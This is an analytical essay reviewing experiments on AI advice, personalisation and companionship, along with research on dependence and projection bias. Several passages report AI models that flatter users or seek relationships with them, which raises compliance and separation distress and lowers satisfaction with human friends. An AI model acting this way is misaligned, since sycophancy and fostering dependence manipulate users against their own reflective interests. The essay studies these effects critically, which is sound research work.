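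In the follow-up, participants were also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" In the first stage, people who had discussed a personal problem and people who had discussed a hobby gave indistinguishable answers on average. On a five-point scale, those who had followed the advice rated it higher than those who had not, by 1.00 points for personal advice and 0.98 points for advice about hobbies.

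The question's wording may account for part of the gap. Someone who followed no advice can't sensibly say that the advice she followed made her feel better, so she may choose a low number because the question doesn't apply to her. In that case, her answer wouldn't show that she thought the advice was poor. Comparing the two groups of followers avoids this problem, because the question made sense to all of them.

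### Crediting the advice for an improvement

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant how to stop lying awake over her brother. It suggests a walk after supper, and three weeks later she is sleeping better and credits the walks. She may be right, but she asked during a bad week. If her worry usually varies between 3 and 7 out of 10, and she asked when it was at 7, it would probably have fallen towards 5 without any advice. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost anything people try at their lowest point look effective.

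Regression to the mean should have affected the trial less than it affects ordinary use, because the researchers decided when the conversations took place. Participants could still have credited the advice with an improvement that had another cause. The researchers randomly assigned people to a topic, but participants decided whether to follow the advice, and those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

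Well-being improved more among people who followed the AI's advice than among those who did not, whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. Acting on advice may do people good whatever it is about, so a person who joins a choir because an AI suggested it may benefit as much as one who books a doctor's appointment. Alternatively, people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues raise both possibilities, and add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

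The timing suggests that following the advice does not fully explain why people who followed it improved more. In the first stage, they had already improved more than the others by the end of the conversation, by 0.05 if they had discussed a personal problem and by 0.13 if they had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, these gaps were 0.11 and 0.17. Following the advice may have widened the gaps, but it can't have caused the early lead, because no one had yet had a chance to act on it. Perhaps people who got more out of the conversation were more likely to follow the advice.

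These results don't show that the followers were wrong to credit the advice. People in the control group said the same about advice on topics such as watercolours, but that advice may have helped them too. They received about 0.4 pieces of it per exchange in the first stage, and more than half of them followed it. If both kinds of advice helped equally, both groups of followers were right. The trial can't rule this out because every group received advice.

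The agreement between perceived benefit and measured well-being doesn't show that the people who followed the advice judged its benefit correctly either. The groups differed on neither measure, but we would expect the same result if the retrospective question measured only how cheerful a person generally is, because random assignment would make the groups' average answers similar. To find out whether the question detects real benefit, researchers need a case in which one group benefits more than the other.

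The people who discussed a personal problem did not make the mistake of assuming that a serious conversation about their health or marriage must have done them more good than a chat about gardening. However, if everyone overrated the advice out of politeness, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

One comparison in the first stage showed a small difference in well-being. The researchers gave the model some participants' personal details and questionnaire answers, and at the follow-up these people's well-being was 0.05 higher than that of people whose model had no such information. The gap in perceived benefit between followers and non-followers was also wider among them, at 1.09 points compared with 0.90. It is mildly encouraging that both measures were higher with the personalised version. But average perceived benefit did not differ between the two versions, and people may have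 given tailored advice more credit just because it felt more personal.

People can also be wrong to blame the advice. In the first stage, around 6% to 8% of participants in each condition developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. Someone who got worse after talking to an AI about her marriage could easily blame the conversation. She might be right, but she might also have got worse if she had talked about a hobby instead.

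A better test would randomly vary whether people follow the advice. Researchers can't order anyone to change jobs, but they could send reminders to a randomly chosen half of participants. Suppose that 60% of people follow the advice without reminders and 80% do with them, and that following it raises well-being by 0.1. If the reminders had no other effect, they would raise the group's average by only 0.02 (20% of 0.1). Detecting this difference would take many more people than the 6,474 in this trial. Even a trial that large would show only the average effect on people who followed the advice only because they were reminded, so Ruth still wouldn't know whether the walks improved her sleep.

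### Feeling better and approving of the advice

The retrospective question asked whether the advice had made people feel better, which is only one thing that might matter to them. Suppose the assistant advised Ruth to apologise to her brother for something she said at their mother's funeral. He takes it badly, and three weeks later she is sleeping worse. She would have to answer no, but on reflection she might be glad she apologised because she thinks she owed it to him.

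She could also feel better after following advice that she would reject on reflection. If the assistant had told her to stop answering her brother's messages, the following weeks might have been her calmest that year. After more thought, she might decide that she had been avoiding him and that the assistant had made this too easy. The advice would still look successful by both her well-being score and her answer to the question.

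Both measures also miss how the advice persuaded people. In the first stage, overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the advice, but in exploratory analyses of its separate components, people were more likely to follow advice from an AI that had flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. Some people may have invited more flattery than others. But under Christman's test of endorsement, someone who felt better might still object if she learned that compliments had persuaded her.

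Two to three weeks may also be too short for some of the advice to have shown its effects. A person who took up running in July can say by August whether she feels better, but someone who turned down a promotion may need years to find out what she lost by it. Frances would not learn how much smaller her pension was until she retired. This may be one reason people with career problems followed the advice least often, although Luettgau and colleagues did not test why.

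### Regret after five days of personalised advice

Regret may be closer to endorsement than well-being is, because a person who regrets something is judging it as well as feeling worse. But the users who expressed regret to Claude did so unprompted, so it is unclear what other users would have said. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which they asked every participant about regret. They had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries with someone who drained their energy and, on the last day, planning a difficult conversation.

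The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the AI. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and another received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had completed beforehand about their personality, values, politics and recent life events. The control version had no information about the person beyond the current conversation. Participants rated both personalised versions as considerably more tailored to them than the control.

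After the fifth session, participants reported how much they regretted the information they had shared or the decisions they had made during the study. Neither form of personalisation made a statistically significant difference. Compared with the control group, regret was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the questionnaire and 0.08 higher with the conversation summaries. A figure caption in the paper nevertheless says the questionnaire version may increase regret about sharing information.

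Such a result rules out large effects better than small ones. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations or more. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range for the questionnaire version is from just below zero to about 0.3. Personalisation may therefore have had no effect on regret or increased it slightly, but it is unlikely to have made many more people sorry they took part.

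The null result also does not show how common regret was, because all three groups talked to an AI. If a third of the people in every group had regretted their conversations, the differences between groups would still have been close to zero. To find out whether talking to an AI causes regret, researchers would need a comparison group that discussed the same topics with a friend or wrote about them alone.

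The regret question also did not ask whether the advice was good. A woman might be content to have told the AI about her sister, but then follow its plan for a difficult conversation and lose touch with her sister as a result. She would have answered the question within minutes of making that plan. Although the question came after five days of conversations, it was too early for people to judge the last day's advice in retrospect, and they had had little time to find out how the earlier advice had worked.

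Participants may also have been unaware of some things they might have regretted. Akbulut and colleagues counted personal disclosures in the transcripts and found that these increased faster over the five days among people whose AI remembered earlier conversations. But those people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. This exploratory finding suggests that some people shared more without noticing.

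The researchers waited until after the study to explain its purpose and tell participants which version they had used. They also offered to delete people's data, and nobody who had completed all five sessions accepted. Requesting deletion takes more effort than ticking a box about regret, so a request would have been strong evidence that someone objected. The lack of requests is much weaker evidence that people approved, since they had just finished a week of paid sessions and may not have wanted to spend more time on the study. Asking about regret again at that point would have shown whether learning how the AI had used their information changed anyone's mind.

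Akbulut and colleagues suggest using reflective endorsement to guide the design of personalised assistants, for example by letting users see and delete what they have shared. This would help users take back information, but it wouldn't reverse a change in habits. After five days, people in the control group and those whose AI remembered earlier conversations were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Ruth's habits changed in a similar way when she let her phone calls to her friend lapse.

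## A month of personal conversations with AI

Five days of conversation is too short to show whether people come to depend on an AI or tire of it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They separately recorded how much people enjoyed the conversations and how much they wanted more. With the friendlier versions of the AI, enjoyment fell while signs of wanting more grew.

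### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back, and stops going when the food gets worse. But a gambler can feel driven to play machines that stopped being fun long ago. A milder version could happen to Ruth. In her first week with the assistant, she might enjoy talking about her brother. By the fifth week, she might find the conversations predictable but still be upset when the service goes down for an evening.

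Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both want the drug in this sense. Evidence that someone has come to want something more than she likes it is therefore a reason to ask whether she approves of wanting it, but it doesn't show whether she does.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how far people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the start and end of the month, they also asked how likely people were to seek companionship from an AI in future. Both questions measure wanting only approximately, because people can be sad to finish a novel without any urge to start it again, and they can expect to do things they would rather not do.

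### A model with adjustable warmth

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Like other language models, it converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a reply. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of answers, one written to seek a relationship with the user and the other to avoid one. They used these pairs to compute a steering vector, another list of numbers that shifts the activations towards either kind of answer. Adding the vector at one layer made the model joke more, claim feelings and experiences, confide in the user and show an interest in them. Subtracting it made the model formal and detached.

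The researchers could vary the model's warmth by setting the vector to any strength, and they used five settings from −1 to +1. In tests, the steered model hardly changed its manner when users asked it to, whereas models given only written instructions changed much more readily. Increasing the vector's strength also raised sycophancy scores, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so some of the effects may come from flattery and agreement rather than friendliness.

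Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person's setting, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, though memory made little difference to most of the results. They did not randomly assign who talked to an AI for a month. Instead, they compared these participants with 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool in a separate study, who had one session and answered further questions about a month later. People willing to commit to four weeks of conversations may differ from people who sign up for one session, and neither study included a group that never talked to the AI. The trial therefore provides good evidence about the effects of a warmer model compared with a colder one, but much weaker evidence about the effects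 of a month with AI.

### Four weeks of ratings

The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking settings (above zero) with people who had the relationship-avoiding ones (below zero).

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
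| Separation distress, average over the month | 6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, at the end | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health, at the end | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, at the end | 0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Habituation, the decline in the pleasure an experience gives as people repeat it, accounts for only part of the fall from 11 points to 4 in the gap between ratings of the warmer and colder models. Ratings of the warmer models dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing fonder of the colder models, which did not try to befriend them. In-the-moment ratings from the first session exaggerated the later difference, and a user choosing between the two after one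 conversation would have had to foresee both changes to predict it.

People found the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the strongest setting put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a setting of 0.28.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI altogether, whereas in earlier weeks they only had to wait until Monday to talk to it again. Some of the rise may have been a response to this loss rather than a sign of growing attachment. That would not explain why people with the warmer models were sadder on average over the whole month.

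The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye. Overall, people with the warmer models were not reliably more likely to do so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which is consistent with growing attachment, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

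After the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers, the difference in the expected likelihood of seeking AI companionship was 5.8 points (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised that likelihood by 7.5 points. In the single-session study, neither warmth nor topic had a detectable effect a month later. Changing what people want may take repeated conversations. But people in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the single-session study had gone a month without the AI. The month-long trial would need a later follow-up to show a lasting change in preferences.

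Well-being did not differ between people with the warmer and colder models. The interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect was probably very small. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer model, but this difference also shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people in the single-session study, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing personal matters. However, the comparison with the single-session study was again not randomised.

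Some people might reject their growing wish for conversations that brought no measurable benefit, particularly if the conversations had replaced sleep or time with friends. Others might look at their unchanged scores and say they had never expected ten minutes of chat to improve their mental health, just as many people keep watching a television series without expecting it to.

### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

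Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more while wanting it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation.

The evidence doesn't fully support that label. The classification used only the direction of each change, so a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counted the same as one whose liking fell sharply. Overall, 68% of people came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less. If the two changes had been independent, about 28% of people would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41), but only 23% did, which suggests that liking and wanting still tended to move together.

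The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model than among those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Relationship-seeking models and personal conversation therefore seem to have led some people to develop the pattern, but the classification doesn't show how many of them minded.

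### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They worked with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversations. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants chose whom they would talk to about personal issues. They could choose both a chatbot and a human, so someone could want to talk to an AI more without wanting to talk to people less.

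| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The study had no group without AI, but the people assigned non-personal topics serve as a partial control. They also used ChatGPT daily and their preferences hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor familiarity with ChatGPT explains the shift in the other groups.

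The main weakness is that the groups already differed at the start, when people assigned personal topics were 11 percentage points more likely to choose AI than those assigned non-personal ones. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large if the three groups had about 330 people each. The final analysis included only about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, because many missed daily sessions or later surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the study if they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preference for AI, and those assigned personal topics still had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end. This makes it more likely that the conversations changed people's preferences, but an adjustment can't fully restore the balance that random assignment is meant to create. The researchers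 also relied on people's statements about whom they would choose and didn't record whom they actually turned to.

Most people in the personal group still chose a human at the end of the month. Some of them had presumably just added a chatbot for worries they had at two in the morning, and they might well endorse that. The change is more troubling for people who no longer chose a human. Whether they are worse off depends on which of their selves should judge, as it did for Frances.

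### Agreement, and satisfaction with other people

An AI might draw people away from their friends just by agreeing with them more. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement might be harmful in those cases. The AI did not remember earlier conversations.

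Participants in every AI group were still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). People who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the sycophantic AI was less satisfied than about 58% of those with the neutral one.

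These effects are small, and the neutral AI was an unusual comparison. The researchers used a second step to remove validating language from its replies, so it was probably less encouraging than an ordinary assistant. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so its members can't be compared with the others on the weekly answers. The trial can't show whether people with the sycophantic AI would have been happier with their friends if they had used no AI.

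Even so, the fall in satisfaction is the result that users seem most likely to reject, because people didn't report that anything had gone wrong with their friendships. The sycophantic and neutral AI groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, though such analyses can't establish causation. The sycophantic AI, which was instructed to agree, may have raised people's standard for being understood to one that Ruth's friend could meet only by never disagreeing with her. That would be a response shift like those Vanier and colleagues describe.

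Participants did not know which AI they had, so their answers don't show what they would have thought of its influence if they had known. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, without labels, for three exchanges each. The sycophantic AI was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. These people tended to explain that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was informed only in that they had tried the alternatives, since nobody had told them that three weeks with the sycophantic AI might make their friends seem less satisfying.

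### What people later said about themselves

The main results of these trials do not include retrospective judgements of whether the AI had been good for people. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) collected such judgements in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. Participants then rated how harmful or helpful the activity had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. A separate questionnaire measured their social health, including whether they were happy with their friendships.

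On average, the two groups did not differ in their verdicts or their social health. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike judged its effects on their relationships much more favourably, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but their social health scores were not reliably better. This suggests that the verdicts depended more on how people saw the chatbot than on how their social lives were going. If so, the verdicts are less likely to match what users would endorse on reflection. The evidence is limited because only 78 people completed the Replika condition. The analysis also compared levels of social health rather than changes, so it could have missed improvement in people who started out isolated.

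*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, a survey of 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment in 2024. During the experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while others used AI as usual. A year later, the respondents rated their agreement with ten statements about problematic use. Several statements described harm from AI use, such as losing sleep, putting off necessary tasks or losing interest in activities the person used to enjoy.

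Few people reported such problems. The average was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 78% of people averaged below 2, the score for "somewhat disagree". Seven people (6.1%) averaged above the neutral midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". People who had been assigned to emotional conversations averaged slightly higher than the others (1.68 compared with 1.52), but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate lasting effect.

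Agreement with one of these statements is fairly good evidence that a person would reject the influence. Someone who says she devotes "excessive time" to AI despite problems has already criticised the habit. Disagreement is weaker evidence of approval, for the same reason that silence was in the conversations with Claude. To agree that AI led her to give up an old hobby, a person must notice that she has stopped and believe that she would have continued without AI. The survey also asked directly about AI's negative impacts, but Suh and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis. The people who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition, so the low scores may understate how common problems were in the original group.

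Self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, on a scale from 5 to 20, over the 14 months from before the experiment to the follow-up. Positive attitudes towards AI declined slightly, but negative attitudes declined as well, so people may just have come to find AI less remarkable. The attitude questions concerned AI in general rather than the pleasure of using it, so these results don't show that people wanted to use AI more but enjoyed it less.

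### Learning from experience, or becoming dependent

Suppose that after a month Ruth would rather talk to the assistant than to her friend. She may just have learned that a chatbot can help with a family quarrel, which she doubted until she tried one. Her basic goals, to be understood and to make peace with her brother, may not have changed.

The shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues fit this explanation. When the researchers assigned an AI to people who would have preferred a human listener, those people found it more supportive than they had expected. After five minutes, their ratings of its emotional support were about as high as the expectations of people who had wanted the AI. People paired with a human stranger also found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. Such learning could explain why people tended to choose the kind of listener they had just tried.

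Alternatively, the conversations may have made Ruth dependent by creating a need that further conversations relieve only briefly. This would explain why separation distress rose in Kirk and colleagues' trial while people felt less and less understood by the AI. Someone learning from experience should want a thing less as it gets worse. But learning could also explain much of this pattern. Even in the twentieth session, people found the warmer models more engaging than others found the colder ones, so they still had a reason to want more. Much of the rise in distress also came when the study was about to end.

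Participants' behaviour after the Replika trial also counts against strong dependence. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the chatbot after the trial, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. However, Guingrich and Graziano had assigned participants to the chatbot, and people who seek out an AI companion may find it harder to stop.

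Learning can also go wrong by being one-sided. Ruth gets new evidence about the assistant every evening and none about the friend she has stopped phoning. Her opinion of the assistant may be accurate while her opinion of her friend is two months out of date. Her preference for the assistant could then come from learning, without any craving, and still be one she would have rejected if she had kept talking to both.

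A trial could help to separate learning from dependence by giving people new evidence about the alternative. After a month of personal conversations with an AI, everyone would keep access to it, and a randomly chosen half would also have regular calls with a friend. Suppose that 43% of participants would choose the AI for personal matters at the start of this stage, and that those who have the calls find them more helpful than the AI. If the preference for the AI was learned, the share choosing it should fall in the group with calls, perhaps to 30%, and stay near 43% in the other group. If it stayed at 43% in both groups, many people would still want the option they now considered less helpful, as we would expect if they were dependent on it. Taking the AI away would be another test, since a learned preference should survive a break without much distress.

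Researchers could also check whether the wish for AI had grown mostly among people whom the AI had helped, as it should if the preference was learned. In Kirk and colleagues' study, personal conversations increased people's expectation of seeking AI companionship but left their emotional health slightly worse than policy debates did. So people probably had not learned that such conversations were better for their mental health, although they may have learned that the AI was good company.

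Even a clear answer would not show whether users approved. One user may know that she depends on her evening conversations and be content with that, while another may have correctly learned that an AI is easier company than her friends and wish she hadn't. To find out, researchers would have to tell participants which version they had used and how it tended to affect people, then ask whether they were glad to want it. If those who had come to want the AI more but like it less were as glad as everyone else, there would be less reason to see this pattern as a sign of dependency. But if many of them wished they wanted it less, they would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and their own judgement would count against the AI's influence.

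## Projection bias in predictions of one's own later tastes

People about to spend a month talking with an AI can only guess how they will feel about it afterwards. The guess matters because someone may agree to try an assistant assuming that she could easily go back to working without it. People tend to expect their future tastes to be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be, which economists call projection bias.

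### Predicting from the present state

In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, expressed the tendency as a formula. They had noticed that people generally know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. The formula uses *u*(*c*, *s*) for a person's utility, or enjoyment, where *c* is what she does or consumes and *s* is her state, such as how hungry she is or what she is used to. If her present state is *s*′ and her future state will be *s*, then:

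predicted utility = (1 − α) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + α × *u*(*c*, *s*′)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts her future enjoyment correctly, and at 1 she assumes her tastes won't change.

Suppose that in January, before she has used an assistant, Ruth rates her enjoyment of writing a difficult letter unaided at 8 out of 10. After six months of help, she would rate it at only 3. If α is one half, in January she predicts a later rating of 5.5 (½ × 3 + ½ × 8). She realises that writing unaided again would be less pleasant, but she expects to lose 2.5 points when she will lose 5. If she could tolerate any rating above 5, she might agree to a six-month trial because she thinks she can always stop, and then find stopping much harder than she expected.

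By July, the same bias affects Ruth's prediction of how much she would enjoy unaided writing after a few months without the assistant. Suppose her enjoyment is now 3 and would return to its old level of 8. She predicts that it would only reach 5.5, because she is judging from how she feels now. This error favours using the assistant, as did her underestimate in January of how hard it would be to stop.

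Loewenstein and colleagues show how this can happen with habits in general. In their model, what people consume today raises the standard by which they judge what they consume tomorrow. People with projection bias underestimate this effect, so they consume too much early on. As their standard rises, they may also consume more than they had planned. In one of their examples, a stressed student takes up smoking, intending to quit after graduation, but is addicted by then. Ruth might likewise plan to use the assistant only for routine letters and later use it for all her letters. The model applies to her only if AI help is habit-forming in this sense, which researchers would have to establish separately.

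An experiment with coffee mugs gives a rough idea of how large α can be. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people given a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The researchers then paid each group for accurate guesses of the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group's guess was a little over halfway from its own price to the other's, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. But these people were predicting what others would do, so the figure may not apply to predictions of their own future tastes.

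The figure for mugs may not apply to AI either. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that α could differ between kinds of change, and even between directions of the same change. For example, a full person might predict hunger well while a hungry person predicts fullness badly. They also mention one possible case in which people get the direction of the change wrong. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but tend to find it more irritating over time.

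### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The clearest evidence comes from a study of office snacks. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later either after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The employees knew the delivery time when they chose between fruit and something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some made this choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon.

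| State when choosing | Chose unhealthy snack, to eat when hungry | Chose unhealthy snack, to eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

(One table in the paper implies 44% rather than 42%.) Both rows show that people took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would be irrelevant a week later. Among people who would be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% of those who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

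Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because these people had been hungry in the late afternoon many times and knew what crisps tasted like. A first-time user of an AI assistant, by contrast, might wrongly expect to enjoy the letters it writes because she doesn't know how cheerful they sound. She could make that mistake through lack of information even if her tastes never changed.

The study also separates projection bias from self-control problems. The researchers returned a week later and let everyone choose again. Among people who had first chosen fruit, 82% of those who were now hungry switched to an unhealthy snack, as did 62% to 69% of those who had just eaten. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Many of those who switched were as hungry or as full as when they first chose, so they had not mispredicted their appetite. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to the extra weight people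 give to immediate pleasure.

Their arithmetic also applies to letters. Suppose that writing a letter herself is worth 25 to Ruth on the day and 200 later, because it keeps her in practice, while using the assistant is worth 100 on the day and 100 later. She counts anything in the future at half its value. For today's letter, writing it herself is therefore worth 125 to her and using the assistant 150. For next week's letter, all the benefits are in the future, so writing it herself is worth 112.5 and using the assistant 100. She plans to write next week's letter herself, but when the day comes she uses the assistant. She might even predict this, in which case a more accurate forecast of her tastes would not help her keep to her plan.

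### Cold weather and catalogue orders

Projection bias also seems to affect decisions in which people have a financial reason to predict their tastes well. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability that the customer would return the item rose by 3.95%. Customers apparently let the cold on that day influence how much they thought they would want the item later, though the effect was small.

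The researchers could detect the mistake because catalogue customers can return a coat. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people who have many chances to buy something, but find it hard to undo the purchase, will on average buy too much, because overvaluing it on a single day is enough to make them buy. Ruth could sign up for an assistant on any evening when letters seem unbearable. She could cancel just as quickly, but cancelling would not immediately restore her enjoyment of writing without it.

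### The gym study and its correction

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) studied whether people foresee forming a habit that is good for them. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit in the first week. A randomly chosen half could then earn another $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, both groups predicted how often they would go in five later weeks.

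Before the paid month, people predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, and afterwards they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Acland and Levy thought people had failed to anticipate their self-control problems. People may also have misjudged how busy they would be, since they made their first predictions at the beginning of term and both groups later predicted fewer visits.

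As separate evidence of projection bias, Acland and Levy reported that people in the paid group went to the gym 0.188 more times a week than the control group in the two months after the payments stopped, and that they had not foreseen this increase. But März (2019) showed in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that the paper had misreported its statistical estimates, and the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. If it didn't, people were right not to predict one, and the study provides no evidence of projection bias. People still predicted more gym visits than they made, but someone can skip the gym without having misjudged how much she would enjoy it.

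### Phone users who foresaw the habit

A larger experiment found a habit that people did predict. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) analysed data from 1,933 American adults who let an app record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time over three weeks. During those weeks, the group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still spent 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit.

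Participants had predicted nearly all of this. They expected the payments to cut their use by 52 minutes a day and part of the reduction to last. If anything, they slightly overestimated how much of it would last.

Yet they barely acted on what they knew. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who understood that the apps were habit-forming could have started cutting down right away to make the money easier to earn later. During those three weeks, the group used the apps only about 5 minutes a day less than the control group, which was 12% of the response that the researchers' model predicted for people without projection bias. Even this reduction may not have been preparation, because most of it came early in the three weeks, whereas people preparing for the payments should have cut down more as the start date approached.

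Allcott and colleagues call this projection bias because people chose as if they were ignoring the habit. In Ruth's case, by contrast, the forecast itself was wrong. If the phone users are typical, Ruth could correctly tell a researcher that the assistant will be hard to give up and still start using it as if she could stop at any time. The same distinction applies to the catalogue orders, since a customer on a freezing day may know that the weather will change but not consider it. Allcott and colleagues raise this possibility about another study that found people are more likely to buy convertibles on sunny days.

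The experiment tested self-control separately. The researchers let another randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In the last weeks of the study, 78% of the group still had limits strict enough to restrict their earlier level of use. The group used the apps 22 minutes a day less than the control group. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who expected to want exactly what she wants now would have no reason to pay for a limit on herself. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%.

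In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. They note that social media has changed since they collected the data in 2020, particularly with the growth of short videos. They also point out that a habit is not necessarily harmful, because it can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. Ruth might keep using an assistant because she has learned to give it better instructions. If so, she would enjoy unaided writing less by comparison, but she would have gained a skill.

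### The end of history illusion

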